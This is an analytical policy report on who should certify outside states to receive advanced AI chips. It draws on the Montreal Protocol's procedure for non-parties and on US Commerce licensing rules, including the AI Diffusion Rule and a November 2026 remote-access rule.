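# Who certifies that an outside state may receive advanced AI chips

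## What has to be certified and who could do it

Advanced AI chips are processors powerful enough to train or run large AI models. The United States began restricting their export in October 2022, mainly to keep them out of China, and allies whose firms make the chips or chipmaking equipment have since joined in. Researchers have also drafted treaties under which a wider group of states would restrict the trade together. Under any of these arrangements, some states outside the group will still want to buy chips, and someone will have to determine whether each one qualifies.

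Certification is a formal decision that a state, or a buyer in it, meets the conditions for receiving a restricted good. The certifier is the body with the authority to make that decision. It may be a treaty body, an exporting government or an agency to which either delegates the job. An outside state is one that has not joined the agreement or group that restricts the trade.

If a certifier approves too easily, chips reach the users the restriction was meant to exclude. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that if it refuses too readily, demand moves to smugglers and offshore providers whom nobody audits. The paper's evidence of smuggling is stronger than its evidence that a supervised channel would have absorbed that demand, but the worry is reasonable.

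### Why chips can be controlled, and how they leak

Refusing an applicant only matters if it cannot buy the same thing elsewhere, and for advanced chips it mostly cannot. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists five places that matter: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Many steps in the supply chain depend on a single company, whereas each of the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group (a club of states that coordinates nuclear exports) watches has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Advanced chips are also only about one in 400,000 of all chips, by an estimate Belfield made with co-authors, so a control regime can exclude the chips in phones and cars. A buyer cannot rely on a stockpile for long, because new generations make the old ones uncompetitive within years or even months.

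*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds two properties. Large training runs need facilities that draw a lot of power, so outsiders can detect them. Processing power can also be counted in operations, so a certifier can set a limit on it.

Belfield expected the concentration to last for the foreseeable future, since it took decades and trillions of dollars to build, but Ansari thinks the window is already narrowing. The timing matters because once a second source of comparable chips exists, an outside state that fails certification can buy from it, and the certifier loses its leverage.

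Governments control these exports through licences, each of which permits a particular shipment or series of shipments. A licence exception is a standing rule that lets qualifying shipments go without a licence. US rules also sort countries into country groups, which determine how strictly the government treats exports to each country. A state's group can largely determine whether buyers there may receive chips before anyone applies for a licence.

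All of this aims to prevent diversion, which means passing a good on to a user or use that the exporter did not authorise. Gomes, citing the US Justice Department, describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers to hide their destination. Belfield, writing in September 2024, had called diversion relatively small. One broken-up network doesn't show how much diversion there is overall, but the US government clearly no longer treats the problem as minor. In November 2026 it named five countries as presenting an unacceptable risk of diversion, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

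Most diversion happens after the sale, when a certifier can see the least. Ansari lists the assumptions behind export controls: that someone can check the end use after delivery, spot re-routing through third countries, and stop barred customers from renting the same computing power remotely. The controls themselves provide no way to do any of these things. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the same problem in China, where buyers can redirect chips after import and shell companies can hide who benefits.

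Rented access to chips is difficult to certify because no chip moves. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. This is a third-hand projection, but even if the true share is half as large, a certifier that only checks chip shipments at the border will miss a lot of computing capacity.

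### What an outside state might have to show

No agreed list of conditions exists, but US rules and the treaty proposals overlap enough to sketch one.

A certifier would first have to establish that the chips, and the models trained on them, will stay where they are. That takes guards, locks and cybersecurity good enough to stop a thief copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). RAND, a US research institute, has a five-level scale for this kind of security. Belfield noted in 2024 that no AI company yet met the third level, at which a firm can probably stop criminal syndicates. A certifier would therefore have to justify demanding more of an outside state than the exporters' own firms achieve.

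Customer checks establish who is really behind an order. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control office, changed the terms for certain chip exports to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the recipient to screen its customers rigorously and to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the exporter should hold records of the data centre's own checks under the November 2026 rule. A data centre that cannot or will not supply enough information raises a red flag, which the exporter must resolve before shipping.

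Limits on use go further because they still apply after delivery. The same rule requires a licence once a data centre rents more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Chips already installed can become subject to the rule if their use changes.

An outside state that receives chips could re-export them, so it may need export controls of its own. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that certifies states, and suggests that it could require such controls for certification. A state that wanted chips would then have to deny them to uncertified states.

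States probably dislike inspection more than any other condition. Soviet objections to on-site visits held up arms control agreements during the Cold War. In the 1990s, American drug companies, afraid for their trade secrets, campaigned against adding verification to the treaty that bans biological weapons. Belfield, who recalls both episodes, would inspect only the largest clusters and sample chips at random. He reasons that a data centre fit for frontier training needs so many chips that sampling should catch a diversion on that scale. Remote checks might replace some visits. An inspector could send a chip a cryptographic challenge and time the reply, which would arrive late if the chip had moved to another continent. Ansari cites estimates that more ambitious hardware, such as meters that count a chip's operations, needs 18 months to four years of development and another four years to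 spread widely.

Some of these conditions fall on a company and some on a government. Under a US scheme for preapproved data centres, as Export Compliance Daily (2024) described it at its launch, the operator could be required to give details of its customers and security, and the host country had to assure the US government that the technology would be safe. The US rule of January 2025 also offered chips to destinations willing to accept security conditions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. The scheme and the rule were both formally removed in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

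Trager and colleagues would certify only the state and leave the firms to its national regulator. The weakness is that a government can pass good laws and then ignore them. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body against money laundering, addresses this problem by reviewing a country's laws and also assessing whether its system achieves eleven defined outcomes.

### Evidence, finding, decision

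Certifying a state takes three acts. Someone collects evidence by reading records, visiting sites or querying chips. Someone makes a technical finding on whether the facts meet the conditions. Someone makes the political decision to allow the trade.

Civil aviation keeps the finding fairly separate from the decision that follows. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and airports. An audit may result in a finding called a "Significant Safety Concern", but ICAO does not ground planes itself. Each government decides whether planes from the audited country may enter its airspace, and Trager and colleagues note that some add their own requirements. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs a separate programme to judge whether countries meet ICAO standards, so in practice the United States repeats the finding before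 it decides. Shipping works similarly. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits states but cannot punish them, while ports elsewhere can detain or turn away ships from a state that falls short.

In the nuclear trade, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out inspections, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts its members' exports of nuclear material to states that the agency's safeguards do not cover. Belfield proposes the same split for chips, with an agency to monitor states and a separate agreement to govern exports.

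Separating the three jobs matters most when a state is refused. A state that failed on the facts can fix the problem and apply again, but if it passed and was refused anyway, everyone can see that the objection is political. When one body does all three jobs behind closed doors, the applicant cannot tell which happened. However, separation slows the process, because every handover takes time and a political body can delay acting on a finding it dislikes.

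### Who could certify

Five kinds of certifier are possible, and real systems mix them.

- All members of a treaty, voting in assembly. Under the ozone treaty, the Meeting of the Parties, the assembly of all member states, judges whether an outsider complies. Everyone inside has a voice and the applicant has none, unless the members choose to hear it.
- A smaller committee of members. Here the fight is over seats. The IAEA guarantees places on its board to the ten states that the previous board judges most advanced in atomic technology. Trager and colleagues also mention weighted votes and decisions by consensus, which in practice tend to favour powerful states.
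- A technical agency with its own staff. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) distinguishes bodies such as FATF, ICAO and the IMO, which monitor whether governments adopt and sometimes enforce good rules, from more intrusive oversight on the IAEA pattern, with inspectors in large data centres. An agency can make findings. Whether states would also let it take the political decision is much less certain.
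- A group of exporters. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is one, and the Missile Technology Control Regime another. For chips the group could be tiny, given the five places that Belfield names. Trager and colleagues remark that the requirements such groups impose are often geopolitical.
- One exporter acting alone. It needs nobody's agreement, but it needs a grip on the supply that others cannot easily replace.

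Only the last of these operates for AI chips. No treaty body has the power to certify a state to receive them. Ansari places the international proposals at the "conceptual or early negotiation stage", and they may not have reached negotiation at all. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for instance, sets out a coalition led by the United States and China that would track chips and limit the scale of AI training. The two governments most at odds over chips would have to run that system jointly. The working system is US licensing, in which the Commerce Department judges the buyer's country as well as the buyer. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), about 40 countries needed licences for advanced chips before the November 2026 rule added five.

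### Four tests for a certifier

A certifier can be accurate and still be a bad one. Four tests bring out how.

The legitimacy of a certification decision depends on whether those it binds had a say in it, received reasons and could appeal. They include the applicant state, companies operating there, and any exporter that has to turn down a sale. Belfield expects a chip regime to draw the same complaint as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that it unfairly divides states allowed to have a dangerous capability from those that are not. He names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as buyers that could resent this. A right to reasons and an appeal would not remove the divide, but it would give an excluded state a way to contest its exclusion.

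Speed, the time from application to answer, matters more for chips than for most goods because chips become outdated so quickly. An approval that arrives two years late may be worth little more than a refusal. Trager and colleagues see a trade-off between speed and legitimacy. Private bodies tend to move faster, while broad intergovernmental oversight is more widely accepted, though a body whose members quarrel too much may achieve nothing. The trade-off does not always hold, since an exporting state acting alone can also be slow if it has few staff or its departments disagree.

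Political bias is present when similar cases get different answers. The natural check is to compare how two states with similar facts but different political ties were treated. The November 2026 list shows how hard that can be. In an interview in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation said that the rule targets countries with known transshipment or large-scale remote access, but that the list omits other markets Washington might want to look into. Those omissions could reflect favour or thinner evidence, or the list could be a first instalment. An alliance can also be relevant to the facts if the ally polices its re-exports better. A difference in treatment is therefore a reason to ask for an explanation, and should be called bias only if that explanation fails.

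Trading is the exchange of access for unrelated concessions, meaning things an applicant gives for access that do not bear on compliance, such as investment, military support or a share of revenue. Better locks at the data centre and admitting inspectors do not count, even if the applicant resents the inspectors, because both bear on compliance. Some terms are hard to classify. The January 2026 rule on China, for example, caps shipments of a product there at half the volume that goes to customers in the United States. The cap protects American buyers' supply and has no bearing on what a Chinese buyer does with the chips, but the buyer gives nothing in exchange. Trading is also hard to prove, because an investment pledge and an approval can come in the same week without the pledge having secured the approval. Where unrelated concessions do influence approval, an outside state with a limited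 budget has less reason to spend it on security.

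## The ozone treaty: a meeting of all members judges outsiders

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty under which states phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. It first covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. A state that stayed out could have kept using these chemicals or taken in factories that moved to escape the limits. Members therefore restrict trade with outside states, but an outside state that keeps to the same limits can ask them to lift the restriction.

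### The rule for outside states

Under Article 4 of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), members had to stop importing the original CFCs and halons from outside states in January 1990 and stop exporting to them in January 1993. Later amendments added chemicals, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. Paragraph 9 of the article therefore treats a state as an outsider for any chemical whose controls it has not accepted. A country that has accepted the CFC controls can still be an outsider for carbon tetrachloride, a solvent that the London Amendment of 1990 added.

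As an exception, paragraph 8 allows members to trade with an outside state if a Meeting of the Parties determines that the state is in "full compliance" and the state has submitted data to show it. Neither the secretariat nor an exporting member can make that determination. Paragraph 8 does not specify the majority needed. By contrast, to tighten the phase-out schedules, members must first try for consensus. As a last resort, they can hold a two-thirds vote, which must include majorities of both the developing countries on special terms and the other members.

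To be in full compliance, a state must keep its production and consumption within the limits that bind members, and it must apply Article 4 itself, which means refusing to trade with other outside states. Without the second requirement, a certified state could buy chemicals and pass them on to an uncertified one. The export controls that Trager and colleagues suggest for certified states would serve the same purpose.

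The standard may have been harder for developing countries outside the treaty than for those inside it. Article 5 lets developing countries with low consumption delay the cuts for ten years, but only if they belong to the treaty, and paragraph 8 does not mention this delay. Read literally, paragraph 8 held a developing country outside the treaty to the rich countries' timetable.

The data are the figures that Article 7 requires from members, mainly how much of each chemical the state produced, imported and exported. Consumption is production plus imports minus exports. The state reports its own figures, and paragraph 8 does not provide for inspection.

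A favourable finding permits trade but does not require it, and Article 2 lets any member take stricter measures than the treaty requires. Exporters also had a reason not to sell, because since 1993 a member has not been able to subtract exports to outside states when it calculates its own consumption. A tonne sold to an outsider therefore counts against the seller's limit. Paragraph 8 lifts the bans in Article 4 but, on its wording, does not change that accounting rule. It also leaves in place the members' promise to discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals. A chip agreement could similarly permit sales of chips to approved outsiders while still discouraging exports of chipmaking equipment.

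National law puts the finding into effect at the border. New Zealand's ozone legislation defines "complying country" to include an outside state that a Meeting of the Parties has found compliant. An official deciding on a shipment can look up the country without reassessing its figures.

### The round of 1992–93

Colombia was the first outside state to benefit. It had sent its data to the secretariat, which the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) provides, and to the members' fourth annual meeting, in Copenhagen in November 1992. The members found it in full compliance and, under UNEP's *Decision IV/17B*, exempted it from the export ban. The exemption ran from 1 January 1993, when the ban began, until the treaty and its amendment entered into force for Colombia.

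The same meeting set up a procedure for other outside states, recorded in ECOLEX's *Decision IV/17C* (1992). A state had until 31 March 1993 to notify the secretariat that it was in full compliance and send supporting data. Any state that did both counted provisionally as compliant, before anyone had checked its figures, and members could export to it until their next meeting. The secretariat passed the data to all the members and to the Implementation Committee, a group of ten members that deals with compliance problems. The next meeting, the Fifth, would then make the final decision after receiving the committee's comments.

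The provisional exemption lifted only the export bans, so members could sell chemicals to the state but not buy from it. This helped a small importer but not an outside producer looking for customers. For members that had not ratified the London Amendment, the exemption mattered only for the chemicals that amendment had added. The ban on exporting those chemicals did not start until 10 August 1993, according to UNEP's *Decision IV/17A*.

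Twenty-three countries and territories filed. UNEP's *Report of the Executive Director to the Fifth Meeting of the Parties* (1993) lists twelve as outside the treaty and eleven as members that had not ratified the London Amendment. The committee considered their cases in Geneva on 26 August 1993, at a one-day session that also covered late data from members and a new reporting form. The table combines the committee's results, from UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (1993), with the full meeting's decisions in November.

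| | Outside the treaty | Members outside the London Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 12 | 11 |
| Satisfied the committee | Guyana, Lithuania, Myanmar, Viet Nam | Belgium, Hong Kong, Jordan, Nicaragua, Poland, Sudan, Turkey, Uruguay, Yugoslavia |
| Had to send more information | Comoros, Congo, Dominican Republic, Gabon, Laos, Madagascar, Mali, Suriname | Malta |
| Received a further exemption in November | None | Jordan, Malta, Poland, Turkey |

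The Philippines had also filed but appears in neither of the committee's lists, perhaps because it had ratified by then.

The committee failed no state because of its figures. Some states left information out of their reports, and the committee asked the secretariat to urge them to send it in time for the Fifth Meeting. The committee noted that the other thirteen states' submissions satisfied decision IV/17C, which had asked for a declaration and supporting data, but it did not call those states fully compliant. This finding could mean that the committee had checked the figures against the limits, or only that the files were complete.

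The full membership met in Bangkok from 17 to 19 November. The meeting ended 359 days after the members had set up the procedure and 233 days after the filing deadline. Of those 233 days, 148 passed before the committee made its findings, and 85 passed between the findings and the end of the meeting.

### How far the members followed the committee

The members followed none of the committee's advice on states outside the treaty. In UNEP's *Decision V/3*, they noted the information these states had sent and asked the secretariat to tell them that the trade restrictions applied to all non-members. Guyana, Lithuania, Myanmar and Viet Nam had satisfied the committee in August, but the members gave them no exemption in November.

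The members extended the exemption for only four states, which had asked for time to finish ratifying the London Amendment. Jordan, Poland and Turkey had satisfied the committee. Malta had not, but it presumably sent the missing information in the autumn, since the members noted that all four had submitted data showing full compliance in 1992. The other six members that had satisfied the committee do not appear in the decision, possibly because they had ratified by November or had not asked for an extension.

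Satisfying the committee was therefore not enough. The successful states had also made a request and were in the process of ratifying, though paragraph 8 requires neither. The members gave no reason for excluding a compliant state that was not about to join. They probably thought a lasting exemption for such states would weaken the trade ban, which was partly meant to bring states into the treaty. Between the Copenhagen meeting and the Executive Director's report of September 1993, 28 countries ratified the Protocol, bringing the total to 122, and 32 ratified the London Amendment. The ban may explain some of these ratifications, but so may the treaty's Multilateral Fund, which helps developing members pay for the phase-out.

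The members added that they would grant future exemptions of this kind only under paragraph 8, which suggests they thought they had been a little generous to the four.

The extension ran for one year, on the condition that each of the four states submit its 1993 data by 31 March 1994 for the committee to consider. At the next meeting, the members found that Poland and Turkey had complied and, in UNEP's *Decision VI/4*, asked both for another year's data by 31 March 1995. That decision no longer mentions Jordan and Malta, presumably because they had ratified. Renewing a certificate every year is more work for everyone, but it means that a state cannot rely for long on an old finding.

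### Later uses, and the Kigali Amendment

In 2003 the members had to settle who counted as an outsider. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) are milder substitutes for CFCs that the treaty also phases out. The Copenhagen Amendment of 1992 limited their consumption, and the Beijing Amendment of 1999 limited their production. This was the first time that controls on one substance had come in two amendments, according to a paper that UNEP circulated for the Fifteenth Meeting. From 1 January 2004, states that had accepted the Beijing Amendment had to ban HCFC trade with outsiders. A state that had accepted only the Copenhagen Amendment could be counted as an outsider or not.

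UNEP's *Decision XV/3* set out, by consensus, a single reading of who counted as an outsider. Developing countries on special terms would not count as outsiders for HCFCs until 2016, when their own limits began. UNEP's *Decision XX/9* records that the members later moved both the limits and the change in status to 2013. All other states had to have accepted both amendments, but a state that had not could still escape the ban until the end of the Seventeenth Meeting, in 2005, if it met three conditions. It had to declare by 31 March 2004 that it intended to ratify the Beijing Amendment as soon as possible, certify its full compliance with the earlier controls, and send data, with an update a year later.

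In 1993, the successful states had differed from the rest in intending to join, and that intention was now a written condition. The members agreed not to class these states as outsiders for the time being. This was not formally a finding under paragraph 8, but it had the same effect on trade.

When that arrangement ran out, the members went back to paragraph 8. Judging by the titles of the decisions in UNEP's *Trade with non-parties in compliance with the Protocol*, they applied it to Belgium, Poland, Portugal and Tajikistan in 2005, and to Bahrain, Bolivia, Chad, Ecuador, Haiti, Kenya and Nicaragua in 2012, just before the new date for developing countries. With Colombia and the four states of 1993, that makes fifteen states in twenty years, counting Poland once. All of them later ratified the amendments they had been missing, so none has used paragraph 8 as a permanent alternative to membership.

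The clause also applies to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which the Kigali Amendment of 2016 added to the treaty. These gases do little harm to ozone but warm the climate. The current text of the Montreal Protocol requires compliance with Articles 2A to 2J, and Article 2J contains the HFC limits. The exception also covers the new bans on HFC trade with outsiders, which take effect only in 2033. A state that has not accepted the HFC limits by then will be an outsider for those gases and can ask the members for a finding.

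### Taiwan

A state that failed to get an exemption could still join the treaty, but Taiwan could not. Membership is open to states and to regional bodies such as the European Union. The UN Secretary-General receives the ratifications, and the UN has not accepted Taiwan as a state since 1971.

Paragraph 8 did not help Taiwan much either, because it too applies to a "State". According to UNEP's *Report of the 5th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1993), the members adopted all their decisions in Bangkok by consensus, and China attended. China would almost certainly have objected to a decision that called Taiwan a state. Taiwan was not among the 23 that filed in 1993, and no later decision under paragraph 8 has Taiwan in its title. Hong Kong did file, but it was then a British territory and took part through the United Kingdom's membership.

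Taiwan did have informal access. Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute attended the Bangkok meeting as an observer, and a non-governmental organisation told delegates about an ozone conference it had hosted in Taipei. Taiwan's government has long said that it follows the treaty's limits voluntarily. None of this could produce a formal finding that Taiwan complied, so each member apparently had to decide for itself how to treat trade with the island.

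The gap would be far more serious for chips. The institute that sent observers to Bangkok had helped found the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC six years earlier, and TSMC now makes most of the world's most advanced chips. If a chip certifier drew its members from the UN, Taiwan would have no seat, even though it is one of the five places whose cooperation the restriction depends on.

### The four tests

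Much of the ozone system's legitimacy comes from every member having taken part in the decision, but the applicants did not take part equally. Jordan, Malta, Poland and Turkey belonged to the original treaty and sat in Bangkok as full members while the meeting decided on their exemptions. Myanmar, Viet Nam, Laos and Comoros could attend only as non-members. Decision V/3 gives the refused states no reasons and no appeal. This was tolerable because nearly all of them could end their exclusion by joining, and they would have had better terms as members. A chip agreement that kept its membership small could not offer that, so it should give a refused state much more explanation and opportunity for review.

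The committee was well designed on paper but worked less smoothly in practice. Its ten members serve two-year terms, and its seats are spread across the regions. The Copenhagen meeting had just adopted its procedure in UNEP's *Decision IV/5*. Bulgaria, Chile and Russia missed the August session. The other seven members sent government officials, mostly from environment and foreign ministries. Cameroon handed in its own data during the meeting, while Argentina and Uganda still owed theirs for 1990, 1991 and 1992. The committee found that 55 of the 100 treaty members expected to report had met their reporting duties, though its breakdown adds up to only 45. Another twelve, including Italy, had never sent any data. Members that failed to report got a reminder and an invitation to talk, whereas outside states that failed to file lost their trade.

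In Bangkok the members also created a potential conflict of interest by electing Jordan to the committee that was due to consider Jordan's own figures the following spring. Jordan may have ratified before the committee took up those figures, but a certifier still needs a rule that members step aside from their own cases.

The system was slow, but this did little harm to applicants because the provisional exemption covered them while they waited. The delay hurt those who missed the deadline, since the members meet only once a year. Provisional approval would be much riskier for chips. If the members had been wrong about Gabon, for example, the result would have been some months of CFC sales to a small consumer. A large shipment of chips can train a model within months and keeps working for years after a refusal. A chip certifier could still use provisional approval for small orders, or for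 rented access that the provider can cut off.

Comparing Poland and Lithuania helps test for political bias, because they are neighbours and both satisfied the committee on the same day, but only Poland kept its exemption. The explanation is that Poland already belonged to the Protocol and was completing one more ratification. That distinction isn't in paragraph 8, but it has nothing to do with alliances. It does not explain every difference in treatment. One non-member, which the report does not name, told the Bangkok meeting that it had finished its internal procedures and only had to deposit its papers. It was about as close to ratification as Turkey, but the members did not offer it an exemption. This is thin evidence of unfairness, since the state does not seem to have asked for one.

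The decisions show no sign that members traded exemptions for favors. The closest thing to a concession was the promise to ratify, which bears on compliance because ratification makes voluntary limits legally binding. Members were also providing money rather than collecting it. In Bangkok they approved a budget of $510 million for the Multilateral Fund for 1994 to 1996. Official minutes would be unlikely to record a private bargain, but an exemption was worth little to anyone, which is probably better evidence against trading than the minutes are.

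### Why the job was easy

No single decision mattered much. UNEP noted in September 1993 that almost all the developing countries that used significant amounts of the chemicals had already joined, so those still outside were mostly small users. Substitutes were freely available and cheaper than experts had predicted. The committee could review 23 files in part of one day because hardly anyone had a reason to contest them. Chip applicants, by contrast, would include rich states that place large orders and have several governments lobbying for them.

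The armed forces used halons to put out fires, so the treaty had small military stakes. In Bangkok, Russia entered a reservation over 400 tons of halon that it wanted to produce for essential uses in 1994. The treaty's technical panel mentioned that NATO was inviting Russia to a conference on the military's role in protecting the ozone layer. The panel also offered to look for recycled halon instead, but finding used chips is unlikely to settle a dispute over AI chips.

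The certifier also accepted the applicants' figures without checking them, although people who worked with such data had a low opinion of their quality. A UNEP official told the committee in August 1993 that many countries relied on voluntary cooperation from industry associations. Customs codes worked reasonably well for pure chemicals but poorly for mixtures. He said the most reliable data came from countries that required a special licence for imports. The World Bank's representative described developing countries that had inaccurate data and no system for monitoring imports. UNEP's list of documents for the members' 2003 meeting also includes a paper on illegal trade. The treaty survived bad data because a small state's errors hardly changed the world total.

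The treaty needed only that total, because a tonne of CFC does the same damage whoever releases it. A certifier could judge a country by its annual production, imports and exports without asking who the customers were. Chips can be counted too, but a state could accurately report how many it had imported while a barred company rented all of them.

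## US Commerce licensing: one exporter judges the buyer's country

A foreign government that wants American chips cannot apply for a finding that its country qualifies, as Colombia could by sending its figures to the ozone treaty's members. BIS puts each country in a class on its own initiative, usually before any particular order exists. A company that wants to ship chips to a country applies for a licence if that country's class requires one, and the licensing procedure involves only the exporter and American officials.

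### From the statute to the shipment

The legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises controls on exports that bear on national security or foreign policy. BIS applies the act through regulations that it writes and amends. The act exempts most of this work from the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires most US agencies to publish a draft rule, take comments before finishing it and defend the result in court. BIS often invites comments anyway, but a court will not ordinarily strike down a rule because BIS didn't.

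Whether a chip needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Commerce sorts destinations into country groups. Group D:1 covers countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 those that raise concerns about missiles, and D:5 those under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 countries in D:5, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but also Haiti and the Central African Republic, neither of which is suspected of training frontier models. Arms embargoes follow from wars, coups and repression, so a state can lose access to chips for reasons that have little to do with how it would look after them.

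A country's class also applies to its companies abroad. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that an exporter needs a licence to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, even if the chips are going to Singapore, Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, 2026).

Two countries that both need licences can have very different chances of getting chips, because BIS attaches a review policy to each licence requirement. Under that policy, officials start from approval, from denial or from neither. They start from denial for most direct sales of advanced chips to D:5 countries, although since January 2026 BIS has reviewed some weaker chips for China case by case. For the Emirates, they start from approval, according to Legal 500.

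A 1995 executive order gives the Departments of State, Defense and Energy the right to review applications. BIS has nine days to do its first checks and pass an application on, and the other departments then have 30 days to make a recommendation. If they disagree, the case goes to committees of increasingly senior officials and can end with the president. The regulations allow 90 days for the whole process, but they don't count the time BIS spends having someone inspect the buyer or waiting for assurances from the buyer's government. These delays are likely in the most doubtful cases.

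Applicants cannot count on the 90 days even without such a pause. The US government answers to no outside body when it decides on licenses, but its decisions can still be slow. Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of applications were stuck, and a US official told Reuters that the backlog was the longest in more than thirty years.

BIS can inspect a buyer's premises before it grants a licence or after the goods arrive. It has had only about a dozen officers posted abroad for this work, and they need the host government's cooperation. Since October 2022 it has had a policy of penalising companies whose governments stall. If a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on a list of unverified buyers. After another 60 days it can move the company to the Entity List, which cuts a firm off from most American technology.

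Because it has so few inspectors, BIS leaves most of the checking to exporters. In May 2025 it gave them guidance listing eleven behavioural warning signs of diversion, according to WorldECR (2025).

### Chips made outside the United States

The foreign direct product rule extends US export rules to a chip made abroad if its maker used certain American technology or software, or equipment derived from them. Hardly any plant can make an advanced chip without some of these. If BIS could control only goods made in America, it would control very little, because TSMC makes most of the advanced chips in Taiwan. The chip remains subject to US rules when a foreign firm builds it into a board or server (National Law Review, 2026). A server assembled in Mexico with a Taiwanese chip can therefore need US permission to be shipped from Thailand to Indonesia.

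BIS has applied the same reasoning to Chinese chips. In May 2025 it warned companies that using certain Huawei Ascend processors could break US export rules and bring penalties including fines and imprisonment, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

The reach of US licensing rules makes US certification count almost everywhere and binds states that had no part in the decision. For example, when BIS rules out one of TSMC's customers, the Taiwanese company loses the sale, but Taiwan's government has no formal say.

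### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) once tried to put every country into a single scheme for chips. Its *AI Diffusion Rule*, published in the last week of the Biden administration, sorted them into three tiers.

The top tier held the United States and 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the European Union. Buyers there could get chips with few restrictions. The bottom tier was the arms embargo group and Macau, where officials would refuse nearly every licence application. Every other country was capped at roughly 50,000 of the leading chips of the time over the years to 2027. A government could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington on technology security. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count towards the cap.

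Data-centre operators could also earn approval themselves. A company headquartered in a top-tier country could apply for a universal approval, which let it place up to 7 per cent of its computing capacity in any one middle-tier country. Other companies could seek approval for a single country, covering up to about 320,000 chips over two years. The security obligations for approved operators were due to start in January 2026, according to JD Supra (2025).

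This certification system had merits. A middle-tier government knew how many chips its buyers could have and that an agreement would double the number. An operator could read the security standard before spending money to meet it. It was much less clear how a country could rise to the top tier. The system also placed 17 EU members below the other ten. That split is hard to defend as a judgement about diversion, because goods move freely among all 27 members and a server in Germany can be driven to Poland without a customs check.

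None of this was ever put into practice, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would issue a replacement later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), industry and American partners and allies had protested against the rule. BIS itself now objected that it would have demoted dozens of countries to second-tier status.

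The replacement took eighteen months. In National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a lawyer compares the agency to a housemate who threw out a working toaster before buying another. Older licence requirements for China and other embargoed countries stayed in force throughout, but companies were unsure which parts of the abandoned rule were still law. Governments had even less guidance, and any that had been preparing to sign an agreement for a higher cap were no longer subject to a cap.

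### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), announced on 15 November 2026 and in effect four days later, removed the tiers and caps. Most countries outside the older restricted groups can again receive chips without a licence, unless the buyer or the use raises a problem. The exceptions are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Shipping advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to any of these five countries now requires a licence, as does reselling them within any of the five.

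BIS gives the risk of diversion as its reason for all of them, but describes that risk as "higher-than-normal" in the summary and "unacceptable" a few pages later. An unacceptable risk sounds like a reason to refuse an order, but the licensing policy fits the milder wording, which only calls for a closer look at each one. Officials will review applications case by case, considering national security and foreign policy, how effective the country's export controls are, and how well its government works with BIS on enforcement.

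The public evidence varies considerably among the five. The toaster article in National Law Review points out that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips, a much higher rank than the size of their economies would suggest. The imports alone don't show diversion, because Chinese companies could apparently rent chips in those countries without breaking the rules as BIS then enforced them, which gave data centres there a legal reason to buy a lot.

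Ryan Fedasiuk gives more specific evidence in his interview with Hindustan Times, where he recalls a White House statement that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand. He calls Brazil the outlier. He does not follow the Brazilian market closely, but supposes that Washington worried about Brazil's growing computing capacity and loose rules on disclosing who runs a company. He may well be right, but an outside analyst should not have to guess why a country of more than 200 million people is on the list.

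No licence is needed in the five countries if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, provided the supplier sends BIS a monthly report naming the parties and their parents, the final destination, the product, the quantity, its computing power and the date. A Malaysian operator therefore needs a licence for servers that an American competitor can install in Malaysia without one. One argument for the exemption is that BIS can punish an American parent far more easily than a foreign one. But chips can be stolen from an American-owned data centre too. The exemption also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage, which Washington probably wants them to have.

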